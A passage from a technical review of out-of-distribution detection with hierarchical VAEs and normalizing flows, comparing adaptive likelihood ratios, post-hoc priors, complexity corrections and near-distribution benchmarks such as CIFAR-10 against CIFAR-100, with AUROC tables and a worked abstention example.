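Training therefore raises the bounds $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ on familiar images, and the ratio subtracts these bounds. Detection may improve partly because the model is trained to give familiar images low scores, whether or not its upper latents encode their content.

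Comparing the model with the plain HVAE is a fair test of the loss because both use the same network. The table gives AUROCs for three-layer models, all using the group's adaptive score, which the next part explains. Places365 contains photographs of places, and LFWPeople contains faces.

| Training data | Novel images | Plain HVAE | Ladder VAE | BIVA | Informative HVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
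| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 0.864 | 0.859 | 0.865 | 0.950 |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.853 | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.398 | 0.531 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 0.401 | 0.562 | 0.601 | 0.633 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flowers | 0.452 | 0.565 | 0.619 | 0.634 |
| CIFAR-10 | LFWPeople | 0.425 | 0.630 | 0.752 | 0.830 |

On colour photographs, the plain HVAE does worse than chance, but training it with the informative loss makes it a useful but mediocre detector. On several of these tests, BIVA gets most of that improvement from its architecture instead. On CelebA, for example, the HVAE with the informative loss scores only 0.016 higher than BIVA.

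The loss also helps when every model uses the ordinary $\mathrm{LLR}^{>2}$. On SVHN, the informative model scored 0.930 and the other three between 0.752 and 0.863, so the new loss improved on the plain HVAE by at least 0.067. There was little to gain on MNIST, where the informative model scored 0.974 and one of the others 0.976.

### Weighting the levels

The second part of Li and colleagues' method avoids the choice of $k$, for which earlier work had relied on the novel images. Their adaptive likelihood ratio combines all the levels:

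$$\mathrm{LLR}^{\text{ada}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} w_k(x)\,\big(\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x)-\mathrm{LLR}^{>k-1}(x)\big), \qquad w_k(x) = \frac{\log p_\theta(x\mid z_{>k})}{\log p_\theta(x\mid z_{>k-1})}.$$

The difference in brackets is how much further the bound drops when the model generates layer $k$ too, instead of inferring it. The weight is the log-likelihood of the reconstruction after that change divided by its value before. If the log-likelihood is −1,000 nats with every layer inferred, −1,100 with the lowest layer generated and −2,200 with the lowest two generated, the weights are 1.1 and 2. The score therefore emphasises the layer at which the reconstruction worsens most sharply. If every weight were 1, the differences would add up to $\mathrm{LLR}^{>L-1}$, the ratio for which the model infers only the top layer.

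With the three-layer informative model, the adaptive score reached 0.970 on MNIST and 0.926 on SVHN. Both are within 0.005 of the best single level, and the adaptive score requires no examples of novel images.

In the five-layer model, the choice of level hardly mattered. The adaptive score reached 0.942 on SVHN, and the four single levels ranged from 0.927 to 0.958. The layers may have become too similar. In *Improving Unsupervised Hierarchical Representation with Reinforcement Learning*, An, Li and colleagues (2024), from the same group, show that several consecutive layers give almost identical reconstructions in a model they call IVAE, which appears to be this one. They argue that rewarding each layer separately for information about the image encourages all of them to store the same information.

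Their replacement treats the encoder's pass through the layers as a series of decisions. Each layer receives a reward based on how well the image can be reconstructed from it, plus a share of the later layers' rewards. The method needs no additional network and works with both bottom-up and top-down inference, so it again changes only the training, not the architecture. Two models trained this way, one on clothing and one on digits, represented the same images similarly at the low levels and differently at the high ones. Like the earlier correlation test by Havtorn and colleagues, this shows that the upper levels are specific to the training data, which is a weaker property than encoding categories.

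The adaptive weights also have a drawback, which is that the same loss in reconstruction makes a plain image look more novel than a detailed one. Suppose that generating another layer lowers the reconstruction log-likelihood of two images by 1,000 nats each. A plain image that goes from −1,000 to −2,000 gets a weight of 2, while a detailed one that goes from −10,000 to −11,000 gets only 1.1. This helps when the novel images are house numbers and the familiar ones are CIFAR-10's photographs, but it should hurt when the datasets are swapped.

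### Repairs to an ordinary VAE

In *Resultant*, the same group (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the adaptive ratio does badly on the swapped test, scoring 0.347 when SVHN is familiar and CIFAR-10 is novel. The likelihood of an ordinary VAE is almost perfect on this pair, and the group argues that a new score should at least match the likelihood wherever the likelihood already works.

A little algebra shows why the ratio can fail this test. Its average on novel images exceeds its average on familiar ones by

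$$\big(\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{novel}}-\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{familiar}}\big) - \big(\bar{\mathcal{L}}^{>k}_{\text{novel}}-\bar{\mathcal{L}}^{>k}_{\text{familiar}}\big).$$

When the novel images are more complex, the ELBO is lower for them and the first bracket is negative. The upper-level bound must then fall by even more to make the total positive. (*Resultant* reaches the same conclusion about complexity, although its derivation treats a high ratio as a sign of familiarity, the reverse of how the detector uses it.)

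The new method goes back to a VAE with a single layer of 200 latent variables and makes two corrections after training. The first replaces the prior. A standard Gaussian covers a broad region that can include the latents of novel images as well as familiar ones. The group therefore fits a second network to the latents that the encoder produces for the training images, and uses its distribution $\hat q(z)$ in the KL term:

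$$\mathrm{PHP}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,\hat q(z)\big).$$

The abbreviation stands for post-hoc prior, and a low value marks an image as novel.

The second correction deals with complexity. It counts how many components of a singular value decomposition, which builds an image up from simple patterns, are needed to approximate the image to a fixed accuracy. Let $n(x)$ be this count and $n_0$ a reference value for the training data. The method adds a multiple of

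$$C(x) = \begin{cases} n(x)/n_0 & \text{if } n(x) < n_0,\\ 2 - n(x)/n_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

to the log-likelihood. With $n_0 = 20$, an image that needs 20 components gets a value of 1, one that needs 5 gets 0.25, and one that needs 30 gets 0.5. Serrà and colleagues' compression-based correction rewarded complexity without limit, whereas this one penalises images that are either much plainer or much more complex than the reference.

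Because both corrections leave the trained VAE unchanged, their effects can be separated completely from those of architecture and training. These are the AUROCs.

| Familiar / novel | Likelihood | New prior | Complexity correction | Both | Adaptive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.249 | 0.396 | 0.878 | 0.945 | 0.942 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.235 | 0.897 | 0.341 | 0.992 | 0.980 |
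| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.695 | 0.733 | 0.756 | 0.580 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.347 |
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.830 |

Each correction accounts for most of the improvement on one of the two standard pairs and little on the other. Together they match the adaptive ratio on both pairs without a hierarchy, and they still succeed on the reversed pairs, as the likelihood does. This weakens the case for using upper levels on far-distribution tests, where a better prior and a crude measure of complexity seem to be enough.

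But the comparison may understate how well the hierarchical scores perform. For the original ratio on SVHN / CIFAR-10, *Resultant* reports 0.642, while Havtorn's group reported 0.939 with its own model. On MNIST / FashionMNIST, the figures are 0.805 and 0.999. So some of the failure in the reversed direction must depend on the particular models or the choice of level.

The combined method also falls well short on some far tests. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it raises the AUROC from 0.378 to 0.818 on surface textures and from almost zero to 0.801 on single-colour images, but it reaches only 0.683 on Places365 and 0.530 on traffic signs, which is barely better than chance.

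Two other repairs also need no hierarchy. *The Tilted Variational Autoencoder* (Floto, Kremer and Nica, 2023) replaces the Gaussian prior before training instead of afterwards. Training pushes a VAE's latents towards the dense part of the prior while keeping them far enough apart to reconstruct different images, and in many dimensions the dense part of a Gaussian is too small for both. The tilted prior gives the latents more room, but the model has to be trained with it from the start.

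*Robust Outlier Detection by De Biasing VAE Likelihoods* (2022) instead corrects a trained VAE's likelihoods when it scores an image, without retraining. The paper also finds that normalising image contrast, a standard preprocessing step, makes VAEs competitive detectors. Contrast must therefore account for a good part of what goes wrong with VAE likelihoods.

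## Up to 2026: Tests on novel images that resemble the training data

Most results so far come from pairs of datasets that differ in almost everything, including how smooth their images are. A test of whether the upper levels detect unfamiliar content needs novel images with roughly the same low-level statistics as the familiar ones. Researchers have run few such tests on hierarchical scores, and the results are much weaker.

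### What house numbers cannot show

A detector can do very well on CIFAR-10 against SVHN without any model of CIFAR-10. When Serrà and colleagues used compressed file size alone, flagging the largest files gave an AUROC of 0.077, so flagging the smallest would give 0.923. That is higher than the hierarchical ratio's 0.891 with BIVA and almost equal to the 0.929 of Glow's last scale. The hierarchical ratio measures more than file size, since it also worked when Havtorn's group swapped the datasets. But differences in local statistics could explain its results in both directions, so neither result shows that the score responds to content.

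Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, found the same weakness in most of the standard tests of the time. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the values of single pixels in CIFAR-10, one colour channel at a time, and used its likelihood to detect novel images. This model cannot represent an edge, let alone an object. They measured detection by average precision,

$$\text{AP} = \sum_k P_k\,(R_k - R_{k-1}),$$

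where $P_k$ is the share of flagged images that are novel at the $k$-th threshold, and $R_k$ is the share of novel images that the detector flags. A random detector scores about the proportion of novel images in the test. That is 50% when the two datasets are equally large, and 10% when the novel images are one class out of ten.

| Novel images | Average precision of the pixel model |
|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
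| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.0% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.8% |
| iSUN (photographs of scenes) | 99.2% |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 classes | 11.2% |

Cropped LSUN, the exception among the standard tests, consists mostly of patches with uniform colour and texture. Simply measuring how much edge an image contains gave about 87.5% on this test.

TinyImageNet is also one of the two near datasets in OpenOOD, so the low-level statistics in a "near" test don't necessarily match those of the training data. Cropping or shrinking the images can make them distinguishable. TinyImageNet shares content with the CIFAR datasets, including kinds of dogs, cats, frogs and birds. Yang and colleagues removed 2,502 overlapping images before using it with CIFAR-100.

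CIFAR-100 is a stricter test for a model trained on CIFAR-10. Both datasets are labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, so their photographs were collected and shrunk in the same way. Glow's ordinary likelihood has an AUROC of 0.517 on this pair, which suggests that the statistics dominating the likelihood barely differ between the two datasets. The test's main drawback is that their classes overlap.

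### Holding out one class at a time

Ahmed and Courville argue that detection matters when the change is semantic. A tool that identifies species from photographs should refer a species missing from its training data to an expert, but it should still work with a new camera or a different compression setting. Which changes are semantic depends on the task. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should still identify the bed.

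They therefore recommend training on nine of CIFAR-10's classes, treating the tenth as novel, and repeating this for every class. For finer distinctions they propose groups from ImageNet: 12 breeds of hound, 10 kinds of car, 9 snakes, 6 spiders and 6 fungi. Repeating the test matters because even classes within one dataset differ in incidental ways. People usually photograph ringneck snakes in someone's hand, for example, so a detector could do well on that class by detecting hands.

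Their own tests used classifiers, not generative models. The simplest score was the classifier's highest class probability, and a low value marked an image as novel. Its average precision on CIFAR-10 was 34.9%, ranging from 14.1% for cars to 49.1% for deer. On the hounds it was 23.9%, compared with 8.3% for a random detector.

Training the classifier to predict how far an image had been rotated, a task that needs no labels, raised the CIFAR-10 average to 40.2%. On the ImageNet cars, the gain was only 0.1 points. Masking part of each training image raised classification accuracy on familiar classes from 96.0% to 96.3% but did not improve detection of unfamiliar ones.

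Neither Havtorn and colleagues nor Schirrmeister and colleagues report a test with held-out classes. Training time is one possible reason. Training Havtorn's HVAE took about two days on a single graphics card of the time, and training BIVA took about a week. At that rate, ten held-out classes with three runs each would take about 60 days for the HVAE and 210 for BIVA, though newer hardware would shorten this. A CIFAR-100 test needs much less computation, since it only requires scoring more images with an already trained model, but Havtorn and colleagues do not report one either.

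Anyone who runs the held-out test should report each class separately. The pixel model's average of 11.2% is close to chance, but some classes could be well above chance and others below it. Images of aeroplanes against an empty sky are smoother than images of frogs among leaves, so a score that still depends on smoothness could look good or bad depending on which class is held out.

### The near-distribution results

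The table shows the results for hierarchical VAEs and flows on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and held-out classes. Schirrmeister's group trained every flow in its rows on a million Tiny Images first, then on the familiar dataset. "Outliers" means the group also used the Tiny Images in the outlier loss, which trains the flow to give general images low likelihoods. "Both flows" means the group also trained the general flow with an outlier loss, using the familiar images as outliers.

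| Familiar / novel | Score | Extra data or labels | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Full likelihood | pretraining | 0.517 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| | Last scale | pretraining | 0.600 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| | Likelihood corrected by PNG size | pretraining, compressor | 0.573 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| | Ratio to general flow | pretraining, second flow | 0.668 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
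| | Ratio, last-scale terms | pretraining, second flow | 0.661 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| | Full likelihood | pretraining, outliers | 0.849 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| | Last scale | pretraining, outliers | 0.854 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| | Ratio to general flow | pretraining, outliers | 0.845 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| | Ratio, both flows | pretraining, outliers | 0.868 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
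| | Last scale | pretraining, outliers, labels | 0.883 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| | Likelihood corrected by FLIF size | compressor | 0.736 (against training images) | Serrà and colleagues |
| | Full likelihood | none | 0.521 | Kamkari and colleagues |
| | Likelihood and dimension | thresholds chosen on the novel images | 0.562 | Kamkari and colleagues |
| | Hierarchical ratio | – | not tested | Havtorn and colleagues |
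| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | Full likelihood | pretraining | 0.492 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| | Last scale | pretraining | not reported | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| | Ratio to general flow | pretraining, second flow | 0.528 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| | Last scale | pretraining, outliers | 0.619 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| | Last scale | pretraining, outliers, labels | 0.670 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
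| CIFAR-10 / TinyImageNet | Last scale | pretraining, outliers | 0.907 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| | Likelihood corrected by FLIF size | compressor | 0.716 (against training images) | Serrà and colleagues |
| | Full likelihood | none | 0.485 | Kamkari and colleagues |
| | Likelihood and dimension | thresholds chosen on the novel images | 0.491 | Kamkari and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 / TinyImageNet | Last scale | pretraining, outliers | 0.773 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
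| Held-out classes | Hierarchical ratio | – | not tested | Havtorn and colleagues |
| | Last scale | – | not tested | Schirrmeister and colleagues |

With ordinary training, switching from the full likelihood to the last scale raises the AUROC from 0.517 to 0.600 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.088 to 0.929 on SVHN. The last scale therefore still has an advantage when the low-level statistics are similar, but a small one. The gain on CIFAR-100 is too large to be explained by which test images the datasets contain, since the sampling error with 10,000 images on each side is only about 0.004.

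The closest results for a hierarchical VAE come from tests on photographs of other subjects. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the adaptive ratio of Li, Wang and colleagues reached 0.634 on flowers and 0.633 on places. Those photographs also differ from CIFAR-10's in framing and style, so CIFAR-100 would probably be harder to detect.

### Which scale separates CIFAR-100

The three scales of Schirrmeister's flow have AUROCs of 0.507, 0.535 and 0.600 on CIFAR-100, from finest to coarsest. Subtracting the corresponding terms of the general flow raises these to 0.557, 0.563 and 0.661. The coarsest scale alone then does almost as well as the ratio of the full likelihoods, which has an AUROC of 0.668.

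The finest scale's ratio detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.846, apparently because house numbers have unusual local detail, but it reached only 0.557 on CIFAR-100. I'd expect this pattern if the last scale holds most of what distinguishes CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

It is some of the best evidence that a coarse scale carries information specific to the training data, although the difference could be in overall colour and layout rather than object category.

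The outlier loss raises the full likelihood to 0.849, and the last scale then adds only 0.005. Most of this improvement comes from the extra images, which are unusually well suited to this test because CIFAR-100 is a subset of Tiny Images. A random million Tiny Images would contain about 750 of CIFAR-100's 60,000 photographs, and many more pictures of the same kinds of things.

The duplicates probably matter little, since Schirrmeister's group found that leaving out the CIFAR images made no substantial difference to the likelihoods. The bigger problem is that the flow learns to reject the broad collection from which CIFAR-100 comes. The AUROC of 0.854 therefore shows how well the flow detects a kind of novelty it was trained to detect, and unanticipated kinds could be harder.

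Swapping the two datasets supports this reading. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, the last scale reaches only 0.619 even with the outlier loss. CIFAR-100's hundred classes cover much more of Tiny Images than CIFAR-10's ten, so the flow learns less from contrasting CIFAR-100 with Tiny Images.

### Repeated runs and reproductions

Schirrmeister's group trained each model three times. With the outlier loss, the standard deviation of the last scale's score across runs was 0.007 on CIFAR-100 and 0.005 on the swapped pair, so a difference of 0.005 between two scores means little. For the last scale with ordinary training, they report only the average, 0.600. Havtorn's group report a single AUROC for each setting and no spread across training runs.

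Li, Wang and colleagues partly reproduced the hierarchical ratio's results on far tests. Their models did about as well as the HVAE from Havtorn's group on SVHN, but much worse on the swapped pair.

The compression-based correction shows that near-distribution results can be much more fragile than far-distribution ones. Serrà and colleagues had tested against CIFAR-10's training images. They could not supply their code or models, so Schirrmeister's group reimplemented the method and used held-out images. With PNG, the AUROC on SVHN fell only from 0.787 to 0.754. On CIFAR-100, Serrà's group had reported 0.736 with the FLIF compressor, while the reimplementation with PNG reached 0.573. The change of compressor accounts for some of that drop, but testing against training images can evidently produce much of the apparent success on a near-distribution test, even when it hardly affects a far-distribution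 one.

The same applies to choosing the level $k$ by its AUROC on the novel images. Even if every level performs close to chance, the best of several will tend to score somewhat above it. A convincing CIFAR-100 test of the hierarchical ratio would fix $k$ in advance or report the AUROC for every level.

### What an AUROC of 0.60 means for abstention

A system that abstains on unfamiliar images needs a threshold, and a weak AUROC leaves it with poor options. Suppose the scores of familiar images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of novel images follow the same distribution shifted up by 0.36. The AUROC is then

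$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.36}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx 0.60,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A threshold of 1.645 keeps 95% of the familiar images. It also accepts $\Phi(1.645-0.36) \approx 90\%$ of the novel ones.

If 100 out of every 1,000 images are novel, the detector flags 45 familiar images and 10 novel ones, so more than four out of five alarms are false. The other 90 novel images reach the classifier and make up 9.5% of the accepted images, compared with 10% without the detector. To catch half of the novel images, the system would have to reject 36% of the familiar ones.

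The table applies the same calculation to other AUROCs from this section.

| AUROC | Example | Novel images flagged at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.517 | full likelihood on CIFAR-100 | 6% |
| 0.600 | last scale on CIFAR-100 | 10% |
| 0.668 | ratio to a general flow on CIFAR-100 | 15% |
| 0.854 | last scale with outlier loss on CIFAR-100 | 44% |
| 0.929 | last scale on SVHN | 67% |

Real scores may not be normally distributed or have equal spreads, so the actual percentages could differ quite a bit. An AUROC of 0.60 is still good evidence that a score contains some information about novelty, but being useful for abstention requires much more.

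Ahmed and Courville prefer average precision for a related reason. When novel images are rare, AUROC can seem acceptable even though most alarms are false. In the example above, with one novel image in ten, the average precision would be about 14%. In Ahmed and Courville's held-out tests, ordinary classifiers averaged 34.9%, though on different novel images.

### Labels, extra images and pretrained features

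Detectors built on classifiers usually do better on near tests, but they also use more information. Schirrmeister's group ran several detectors on the same CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test, which shows how much some of these advantages contribute. The full likelihood scores 0.517, and using the last scale adds 0.083. Training against general images then adds 0.254, and class labels add another 0.029. To use the labels, the group gave each class its own Gaussian in the flow's latent space and treated the other classes as outliers.

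An older classifier-based detector that had both labels and general images reached 0.933 on the same test, 0.050 above the flow with the same kinds of information. The gain from each step depends on the order of the steps, since the last scale adds almost nothing once the outlier loss is in place. In either order, the extra images matter far more than the choice of level.

The classifier's advantage is larger on the swapped pair, where it reached 0.757 and the flow with labels reached 0.670. Neither method is close to reliable on that pair, even with labels and a million general images.

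Scores that aren't hierarchical also do poorly on near tests. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), an updated version of the benchmark, reports that detectors often have a much higher AUROC on its far datasets than on its near ones. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) uses SSB-hard and NINCO as the near datasets for a 200-class version of ImageNet.

That paper runs its CIFAR detectors on one kind of classifier, a ResNet-18, which makes their scoring rules easier to compare. Comparing a flow's AUROC with theirs would not isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because the classifier, unlike the flow, has learned from labels.

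Pretraining can also matter more than the scoring rule. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Yucen Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on ImageNet-OOD, whose images show objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes. They set each threshold to keep 95% of familiar images. A ResNet-50 accepted between 77% and 82% of the novel images as familiar, depending on which of four common scores was used. With the same scores, DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on unlabeled internet-scale data, accepted between 45% and 56%. The networks also differ in size and design, so pretraining is not the only cause.

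Pretraining can also expose a model to the novel data. Yucen Li's group found that detection improved sharply for the best networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. Training a flow against Tiny Images and then testing it on CIFAR-100 has the same problem.

### Whether detectors ask the right question

Yucen Li and colleagues argue that a detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution, and that better scores will not fix detectors that measure something else. Detectors that use a classifier's confidence measure whether the classifier is unsure which familiar label to assign, and detectors that use its features measure whether those features are far from the training features. Both kinds can therefore miss novel images and flag familiar ones.

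For example, the group trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely, and a standard distance score had an AUROC of only 0.537. Conversely, many familiar ImageNet photographs contain several objects. The classifier has low confidence on these, and confidence scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

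Generative models avoid the dependence on labels, but the group thinks they also estimate the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is novel are

$$\frac{p(\text{novel}\mid x)}{p(\text{familiar}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid\text{novel})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{novel})}{p(\text{familiar})},$$

and a generative model of familiar data supplies only one of the densities. Their one-dimensional example has familiar inputs from a Gaussian with mean 0 and novel inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags inputs far from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, with its mean far to the left, flags the largest inputs and reaches 0.921, the best possible result.

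Something similar happened with RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on faces. Better likelihoods did not consistently improve the detection of CIFAR-10, and the AUROC eventually fell as the likelihood rose. This is a reason for caution about the suggestion from Havtorn's group that larger models with better likelihoods might detect novel images better. However, the experiment did not test that suggestion directly, because it used the plain likelihood rather than a score from the upper levels.

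A diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet often reconstructed noisy pictures of surface textures accurately, although it had never trained on them, and its loss was a very poor detector of those textures. But the loss was reasonably good at detecting photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist.

This critique is a stronger argument against guaranteed detection than against practical detectors, because a detector that measures the wrong quantity can still be useful if that quantity is often related to novelty. The group's own experiments show that larger pretrained networks and training on outliers usually improve the detection of new classes.

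They also call part of the error irreducible, and estimate it by training a linear classifier to separate familiar from novel features. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 network, the classifier's AUROC is more than 0.05 below 1. But a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. An error of that size would also mean that the features contain most of the necessary information, and that the harder task is finding it without examples of novel images.

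Likelihood ratios are another approach, because their second density represents the novel data, as Bayes' rule requires. The ratio to a general flow attempts this directly, using Tiny Images to represent all unfamiliar images. However, it reaches only 0.668 on CIFAR-100, so including a density for novel data does not by itself produce a good detector.

The critique also supports using something like upper levels. Suppose a dataset is half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, all equally common within their species. A model that captures every breed makes a typical dog 100 times less likely than a typical cat, and this difference doesn't help detect other animals. Yucen Li's group therefore suggest modelling a coarser description of the image that keeps only the differences that matter. The upper levels of a VAE or flow could provide such a description, but they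 are trained without information about which differences matter to the user.

Choosing the description afterwards has the same problem as choosing $k$. When the group kept only the 32 feature directions that best revealed ImageNet-OOD, detection improved on that dataset but got significantly worse on textures and iNaturalist.
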